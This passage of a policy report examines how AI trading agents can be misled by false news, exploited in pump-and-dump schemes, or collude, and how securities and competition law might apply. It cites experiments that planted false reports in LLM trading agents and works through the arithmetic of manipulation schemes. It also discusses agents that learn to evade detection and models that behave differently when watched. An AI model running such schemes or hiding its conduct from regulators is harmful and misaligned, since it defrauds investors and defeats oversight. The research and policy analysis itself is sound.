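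The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 caused a larger move in the other direction. According to the headline, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs on all countries except China. The claim spread on X, CNBC showed it on air, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, rose to a gain of 3.4%. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the rise disappeared within the hour. The index ended the day down 0.2%.

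People clearly did much of the spreading. The headline apparently began as a misreading of a television interview in which Hassett answered a question about a tariff pause without confirming one. Algorithms probably helped the price move so fast, but human traders were also watching for tariff news. No evidence has emerged that anyone planted the claim to profit from it.

Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose by 9.5%. An agent that judged the false headline only by how plausible it sounded would have had little reason to reject it.

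Single shares can move much further than an index. As an example of algorithms reacting alike, Meng and Chen cite a 67% jump in the share price of the ride-hailing company Lyft after a typing error. In its results for the end of 2023, Lyft forecast that a profit margin would grow by 5 percentage points when it meant half a point. But people who read the announcement had the same reason to buy, and the jump came after the market had closed, when fewer people trade and each order moves the price more.

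### False news in tests of trading agents

Experiments can show for certain who reacted. Wang and Saxena gave false reports about 15 US stocks to their small GPT-4o-mini trading agent. The reports changed its decision in 62% of runs, while attempts to override its instructions succeeded in only 14%. In 150 runs without any false text, the decision never changed.

In the tests where the researchers meant a false report to push the agent in a particular direction, 87% of its changed decisions went that way. The average false report led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it had available.

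Success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the agent was already planning to buy, although each stock was tested from only one starting position. Two of the false reports changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run, so a striking enough report could override whatever it had planned.

A larger model resisted some types of false report but not others, and GPT-5 did no better. When several agents debated, the false reports still succeeded 74% of the time. Arranging the agents in a hierarchy cut that rate to 9%, although the false story still appeared in their discussions before the final decision.

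Other studies that Wang and Saxena summarise also found harm, but of varying size. Rizvani and colleagues found that altered headlines reduced a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The AutoRedTrader project reports a success rate of about 27% on Bitcoin data. Of two studies of groups of agents, one found no arrangement that was inherently safe, while the other found that a well-chosen arrangement could weaken the effect. These results are not directly comparable because the systems and measures of success differ.

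Wang and Saxena argue that one post could move many portfolios at once, since agents read the same feeds and follow similar rules. But they tested only individual decisions, not many agents trading in the same market. The redemption game gives reason to expect some disagreement when the evidence is mixed. Together, the two experiments suggest that agents running the same model may disagree about ordinary news but act together on a report that seems decisive, though neither tested this directly.

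A manipulator would therefore benefit most from a dramatic claim, but these are often the easiest to check. An agent could look for an official announcement before trading, although waiting would cost it money whenever the news was true and the price moved first.

### Victims that look like conspirators

An outsider could use correlated agents as the followers in a pump-and-dump. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker could take a position before publishing a false report. The rest of this argument is an inference from the earlier theory.

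The share in this example again costs $10, and its price changes by one cent for every 1,000 shares bought or sold. An outsider buys 10,000 shares and publishes a false report. Two hundred agents that belong to different clients read it, and each buys 500 shares.

| Trade | Number of shares | Price before and after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider buys | 10,000 | $10.00 to $10.10 | $10.05 |
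| The agents buy | 100,000 | $10.10 to $11.10 | $10.60 |
| The outsider sells | 10,000 | $11.10 to $11.00 | $11.05 |
| The agents sell after a denial | 100,000 | $11.00 to $10.00 | $10.50 |

The outsider gains $10,000 before fees, and the agents' clients lose $10,000 between them, or $50 each on average. Most clients might not notice a $50 loss, which would make complaints less likely. If the report persuaded only 62% of the agents, the gain would be $6,200.

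This scheme avoids the main weakness of the ten-agent group, because the outsider has no partners who could sell early and does not need to agree on an exit signal or divide the profit. The agents in earlier experiments enforced their agreements poorly, so exploiting agents that react alike looks easier than organising a conspiracy. But the outsider has to publish something false, which investigators can find, whereas a group that manipulates only by trading leaves no such statement.

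The trading records would show 200 accounts that bought within minutes of one another and later sold together, so an investigator might well suspect a conspiracy. The order of the trades would help to clear the agents, because they all bought after the report appeared, while the outsider bought before it. Their losses would also help to clear them, since members of a successful conspiracy should make money.

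Neither sign is conclusive. Many participants in the cryptocurrency pumps bought late and lost money. A colluding group could also publish a false report to attract correlated agents, and the records would then include both conspirators and victims. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know who held the share before the report came out and how each agent learned of the report.

### A forged signal to sell

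A group that relies on a message as its signal to sell is vulnerable to anyone who can forge that message. No experiment appears to have tested this with colluding traders, so what follows is also an inference.

Suppose the ten agents have bought 100,000 shares at an average of $10.50, lifting the price to $11, and are waiting for followers. An outsider who knows of the plan sells 10,000 shares short at an average of $10.95 and then sends a false exit signal. The group sells everything, and the price falls from $10.90 to $9.90. The agents receive an average of $10.40 a share and lose $10,000 in total. The outsider buys back 10,000 shares at an average of $9.95 and gains $10,000.

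A group could require a digital signature on each message to prove which member sent it, but the signature wouldn't prove that the message is true or that the sender is acting for the group. A member could tell the others to wait before selling, then sell its own shares first. The retail trader in the MOON run acted on false announcements of this kind.

Keeping the exit time secret makes it easier to forge the signal to sell. If the exit comes at a random moment, members can't plan to sell just before it, but they also can't recognise a false signal by its timing. If each agent checked the message with the other nine before selling, the group would be safer from forgery, but any member could use the delay to sell first.

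Using the share price as the signal to sell avoids forged messages, but outsiders can trade to move the price to the agreed level. If the group has agreed to sell at $12 and the price is $11.50, an outsider would have to buy 50,000 shares for $587,500 to raise it to $12. Provoking the agents into punishing one another may be much cheaper. The Q-learning traders that Dou and colleagues studied responded to a random order worth 2.5% of their average trade as if one of them had cheated.

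The tests of false news do not show how often language-model agents would fall for a forged exit signal. Whenever Wang and Saxena's agent held a stock, it was already planning to sell, so fake bad news could not change its decision. A test of how vulnerable a group is to forged signals would have to give a false reason to sell to agents that intend to hold their shares.

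## What the law can reach and whom it can deter

A group that pushes up a share price and sells together could break securities law, which forbids market manipulation, and competition law, which forbids cartels. Lawmakers wrote both with people and firms in mind, and no confirmed case has yet tested how they apply to trading agents that made such a plan themselves.

### Purpose and intent in US law

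Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the American rule that best fits the scheme. It bans a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The ban covers anyone who does this "alone or with one or more other persons", so prosecutors don't have to prove an agreement. They also don't need to show that anyone made a false statement.

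In the opening example, the conspicuous purchases meant to attract followers fit section 9(a)(2) closely. The quiet purchases before them do not fit it on their own, because a buyer who hides orders isn't trying to induce others to trade.

Section 10(b) of the same Act is broader, banning any "manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks the SEC's rules. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a violation requires scienter, the intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger of misleading people.

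Courts disagree about whether genuine trades alone can be manipulative. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the appeals court in Washington accepted that a trader's purpose alone can make trading manipulative. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the appeals court in Philadelphia required more, such as conduct that deceives the market about supply or demand. A group that makes no public claims and never trades with itself would therefore have a better defence in some courts than in others.

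### Effects in European law

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 defines manipulation mainly by its effects. A trade or order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, or if it secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The regulator does not have to prove intent. A trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved.

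Article 12 also covers people who spread false information when they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. It also covers "persons acting in collaboration" who gain a dominant position over the supply of an instrument and so fix its price. Criminal penalties come from a separate EU directive, which does require intent. The UK kept Article 12 nearly unchanged after it left the EU.

### The agreement that cartel law requires

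Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Rivals do not break it merely by watching each other and knowingly acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court refused to let a case proceed on parallel conduct alone.

A joint buying programme can be a cartel. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court condemned oil companies that had arranged to buy up surplus petrol to support its price. But in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Court dismissed an antitrust suit against investment banks because it saw a conflict with the regulation of share offerings. A judge might likewise dismiss an antitrust suit against a group that manipulates share prices and leave the matter to the SEC.

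Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements between businesses and "concerted practices", in which businesses knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. A concerted practice requires some contact between the businesses, so each is free to adapt independently to what it sees its rivals doing. The article applies only to "undertakings", meaning entities engaged in economic activity, and it's doubtful whether a private person investing savings qualifies.

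It is harder to say what counts as an agreement when software is involved. If one agent proposes a target and nine accept, the messages look like an agreement, but the agents' clients never saw those messages. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. But that rule concerns commercial contracts, and a court would not have to extend it to conspiracies.

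### The three routes under each rule

The table applies these rules to a group that pushes up a share price and sells to followers. The entries are inferences from the wording of the rules and from older cases.

| Rule | Explicit collusion | Tacit collusion | Correlated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(2), US | Illegal if a person meant to draw others in, doubtful if only the agents planned it | Doubtful | Lawful |
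| Section 10(b), US | Illegal if a person had scienter, though some courts also require deception beyond the trades | Probably lawful unless a person knew or was reckless | Lawful |
| Article 12, EU | Illegal | Probably illegal if the price becomes artificial | Usually lawful |
| Sherman Act, US | Probably an agreement, but securities law may take precedence | Lawful | Lawful |
| Article 101, EU | Illegal between businesses, doubtful between private investors | Lawful without contact | Lawful |

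Tacit collusion is the hardest case, and whether the law reaches it depends on what the agents have learned to do. The programs in the first simulation by Dou and colleagues only traded less than they would have under competition. Each order was a genuine purchase or sale, so it is hard to see what false signal it gave. Such restraint is probably lawful everywhere. The planning programs in the second paper pushed prices above the true value and sold to followers. Article 12 could cover that conduct even though nobody intended it, while an American prosecutor would have to find a person with the necessary purpose.

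Correlated agents are usually safe from manipulation charges because each one places a genuine order to buy shares. If 200 of them buy after reading a false report, together they may drive the price to an abnormal level, but a regulator would struggle to treat any one order of 500 shares as manipulation. The person who planted the report faces much greater legal risk under both systems.

### Who would answer for the agents

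Prosecutors have dealt with manipulative software before, by proving what a person asked it to do. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was convicted in 2015 of placing orders he meant to cancel. He had commissioned a program to place them, and the programmer testified about Coscia's instructions. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer had known and believed. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so their behaviour could be traced to choices a person had made. When an agent finds a strategy for itself, its behaviour can't be traced to a person's choices in this way.

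A client who asked only for a good return and knew nothing of the plan would probably lack scienter under US law. The client might still lose the profits, because US courts can order innocent people to give up the proceeds of someone else's fraud if they have no legitimate claim to them. A client who learns what the agent is doing and leaves it running is in a worse position, because that starts to look reckless.

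In Europe a client has more to fear. Article 12 requires no intent, so a regulator could argue that orders from the client's account are the client's orders. Competition law provides a closer precedent. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Latvian tender in which an outside adviser to one bidder had also prepared bids for its rivals. The court held that a business can be liable for an independent adviser's collusion in any of three situations:

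- the adviser was in fact working under the business's direction or control;
- the business knew of the plan and meant to contribute to it;
- the business could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

A business that runs its own trading agent could fall under the first of these even if it had never heard of the plan, and under the last if it had read the research on collusion and still connected the agent to other traders' agents.

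A broker or fund that deploys agents for clients has duties that do not depend on intent. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls over the orders they send to an exchange, and the SEC can penalise a broker for failing to supervise its staff properly. EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, limit their orders and monitor for manipulation. A regulator may find it much easier to prove that a firm had poor controls than that it intended to cheat.

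The vendor may be the only party that could have foreseen the scheme. It knows how it trained the agents, and it may have seen them push up prices in a simulation. If it sold the agents anyway, the SEC could accuse it of knowingly or recklessly helping the fraud, although investors who lost money could not sue it on that ground. The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the scheme. It may not know that a client uses the model to trade, and the model's ability to write a message proposing a pump is part of its general ability to write.

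Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved when automated transactions go wrong. Firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

### Why a fine may not deter an agent

A fine deters people because they might have to pay it. Suppose a client stands to gain $10,000 from a scheme, and the authorities catch 5% of such schemes. A client who cares only about money will refuse to take part if the fine is more than $200,000, since 5% of that is $10,000. Prison may deter the client further, since wilful violations of the Securities Exchange Act carry sentences of up to 20 years.

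A trading agent rewarded for the profit in its account has no reason to respond to either threat. If the client pays the fine a year later from a bank account, the agent's reward is still $10,000. The fine can affect the agent only if somebody changes its training, instructions or permissions.

Training could include a simulated regulator that subtracts $300,000 from the agent's reward whenever it detects a scheme. If a scheme makes $10,000 before penalties and the detection rate is 5%, the expected penalty is $15,000, so the scheme loses $5,000 on average and the agent should learn to avoid it. But if the agent can cut the detection rate to 2% by spreading its orders over more days, the expected penalty falls to $6,000. The scheme then earns $4,000 on average, and the agent learns to hide it.

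Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep*, foresaw this problem and said that firms would need to test whether an agent valued compliance itself or only avoiding getting caught. He also suggested training agents on the regulators' rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic has trained models to follow a written "constitution". Firms would have to repeat the training so that the agent did not forget the rules, and update it whenever the agent's behaviour departed from what the regulator intended.

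An agent can follow a rule book more easily for some offences than for others. It can check whether it is about to trade with itself, but it can't easily judge whether a price has become artificial, especially if it sees only its own orders and the harm comes from the combined orders of ten agents. Instructions have a similar limit. When Keppo and colleagues told pricing agents to avoid collusion, the agents went almost to the opposite extreme.

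Restricting an agent's permissions works even if the agent doesn't understand the law. A broker can stop it from communicating with other clients' agents or from buying thinly traded shares. The penalty then has to influence whoever sets the permissions, whether broker or client, and ordinary fines can do that. Although clients can't be deterred from joining a plan they don't know about, fines can deter them from using an agent without these limits.

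### Whether the law needs to change

Goldstein argues that regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without them. Algorithms can reach the same result without either, so he thinks the approach may have to change, and that the case for change is even stronger for manipulation than for collusion. His argument holds well for cartel law and the American rules on manipulation, but it is weaker for Article 12, which already allows a regulator to act on the effects of trading.

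Joseph A. Hall (2026) writes in Law360 that US securities laws often depend on an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed, and that agentic AI may make that person hard to find. Earlier in the year, he had treated two situations as hypothetical. In one, a system develops a manipulative strategy that no human designed, which is close to the second simulation by Dou and colleagues. In the other, systems coordinate without any agreement among the people who deploy them, which is close to the first simulation.

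*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), by Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl, argues that self-learning traders could manipulate markets or collude tacitly without direction from their human operators, and that the opacity of these systems undermines legal tests of intent and causation. Causation would be difficult to prove even under Article 12, because a regulator has to connect particular orders to a misleading signal or an artificial price.

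Azzutti went further in *AI trading and the limits of EU law enforcement in deterring market manipulation* (2022), proposing to define manipulation by the harm it does, spread liability over several parties, and reward private "bounty hunters" who uncover it. Rewards could help because public trading data reveal so little, while a vendor's employee or a member of the group may hold the agents' logs. Defining manipulation by harm is riskier, because honest buying also moves prices, and people who follow it can lose money even when nobody manipulated the price.

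Others think existing law goes far enough. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, conclude that companies cannot escape antitrust liability by saying that an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to examine how a company designed and supervised its system, and whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the result. They also describe hidden instructions in online content that could make rivals' agents coordinate their prices. A company whose agent obeyed such an instruction would be partly a victim, and whether it was also liable would probably depend on whether it could reasonably have foreseen this.

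A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint predicted nine years ago that profit-seeking algorithms would learn to collude and that the law would be badly equipped to deal with them. He now thinks that legal doctrine does reach AI agents and may reach too far. He discusses an experiment in which two language-model agents set prices after being told to maximise profit and given no way to communicate.

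These positions conflict less than they appear to. Prompers and colleagues focus mostly on businesses, which have compliance staff and can be expected to test their systems. Goldstein and Joseph Hall describe cases in which no person planned anything. The gap in US law is widest when an ordinary client's agent takes part in a scheme that neither the client nor the broker could have predicted. Punishing the client for fraud would be unfair and would deter little, but letting the client keep the profit would reward careless delegation. Recovering the profit without alleging fraud seems better, and US courts can already order this in some cases.

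### What the authorities have said

In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall described risks that might arise in the future from "deep trading agents", which use neural networks to choose and carry out strategies. He said he did not see these risks in the market at the time. He imagined two such agents, "Val", which trades on what assets are worth, and "Flo", which predicts what other traders will do. Flo worried him more in one respect, because it might learn that unstable markets bring the largest profits and so amplify a shock on purpose. It might also learn to collude with similar agents.

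In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Jakubowski reports that he warned of volatility and threats to liquidity as well as collusion. All three dangers were already in the 2024 speech, which cited the first simulation by Dou and colleagues, so the new warning seems to show growing urgency rather than new evidence. The bigger change was in the market, where Robinhood had by then opened trading agents to ordinary investors.

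Sarah Breeden set out the Bank of England's thinking on regulation in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was probably unrealistic. She added that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown.

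In blunter remarks at the same event, she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Hong Kong news report. She also said a human must be responsible for the model. This is compatible with her doubts about a human in the loop, since a person can answer for an agent without approving each trade.

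The Bank of England is studying some of these questions in Project Logos, a joint experiment with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The project places language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which features of their design cause herding. In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its tests fit the correlated route best because herding needs no plan. A result about herding would not show whether agents can sustain a conspiracy.

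The UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has been more confident about its existing powers. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, called for more awareness of risks across the whole system. But he did not ask for new powers over AI when he gave evidence to Parliament in October, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA holds senior managers personally responsible for their firms' AI systems. It also plans a framework for agents covering their identity, delegated authority and accountability, and will extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses.

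A survey by the Bank and the FCA suggests how many firms this might affect. Of 105 firms that completed the full survey, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover every use of agents in finance, so fewer firms must be using them to trade shares. They also leave out individuals who connect their own agents to a brokerage account.

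American statements are less specific. In a speech on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets and called for safeguards against collusion, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that AI agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to harm investors or markets. The SEC's main earlier proposal on brokers' predictive software concerned conflicts of interest, and the agency withdrew it in June 2025.

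ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement was about services to retail investors and did not cover collusion among agents.

### What each remedy would stop

#### Testing in simulated markets

Testing before deployment is the most promising remedy for tacit collusion, provided that the test includes other agents, since an agent tested alone has nobody to collude with. In 2024, Jonathan Hall recommended multi-agent test markets and deliberately hostile scenarios. He also recommended continued testing after deployment, because agents can change one another's behaviour as they learn.

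A test's result could depend on the simulated market. An agent like Dou and colleagues' planning programs might pass in a market with few followers and then pump prices in a real market with many. A test for explicit collusion would need a message channel and agents from other vendors. Running hundreds of copies of an agent on the same news would reveal correlated trading. A language-model agent might still recognise the test and behave better than usual, a possibility that Breeden also raised.

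#### Kill switches

A kill switch stops an agent, or a whole market, after something has gone wrong. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This is useful when correlated agents all sell into a falling market, but it does little against two weeks of quiet buying, because nothing looks like an emergency.

A pause in trading of a single share could disrupt the group's exit. US exchanges briefly halt trading in a listed share when its price moves too far from its recent average. Suppose a halt begins after a 20% fall, and the ten agents in the opening example sell one after another from $3.20. Trading stops at $2.56, when six agents have sold all their shares and the other four still hold most of theirs. The risk of being left with shares would give each member an even stronger reason to sell first, which should make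 the group harder to hold together. But the halt would also prevent followers from selling.

#### Position limits

The group's profit depends on how many shares it holds, so limits on holdings directly reduce the profit it can make. In the example where ten agents hold 100,000 shares and followers buy another 100,000, the group makes $100,000. If a limit halved the group's holding and the followers bought as much as before, the group would make $50,000.

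A limit on each client is easy to evade by adding clients. A limit based on trading volume would be stricter. In the opening example, each agent bought about 2,000 shares a day during the quiet stage, or 5% of normal volume. If brokers capped each agent at 1%, the group could buy only 40,000 shares in those two weeks, instead of 200,000. Fifty agents could still buy the original amount, but a larger group has more members who might sell early. The cap would work the same way whether the agents had an agreement, had learned to coordinate or were only correlated. It would also inconvenience honest investors in small companies.

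US law treats people who act together to buy, hold or sell shares as a single owner for disclosure purposes. Once they hold more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, they must report their holding. The ten agents' 250,000 shares would exceed 5% only if the company had fewer than five million voting shares. The rule also works only if somebody knows that the group exists.

#### Duties on those who deploy agents

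Duties to keep logs, restrict messages and monitor trading are most useful against explicit collusion because they remove the easiest way to agree and preserve evidence if the agents agree anyway. They also let a regulator hold someone responsible without proving intent, which would close much of the gap that Joseph Hall describes.

Such duties are harder to impose on a person who builds an agent at home. The broker can refuse the agent's orders, but two such agents could make their plan on a public forum and send their brokers only ordinary orders.

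#### Diversity of models

Using agents with different models, data and instructions helps reduce correlated trading. It may also weaken tacit collusion, as it did in some of the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but it would not stop an explicit plan that agents can share in plain language.

Regulators would also find it difficult to require diversity among the models that agents use. Jonathan Hall expected that once firms agreed on the best type of model, investors would have little financial reason to support alternatives. A regulator could cap any one model's share of trading, but it would first need to know which model each agent runs on. Even then, models from different companies may react alike.
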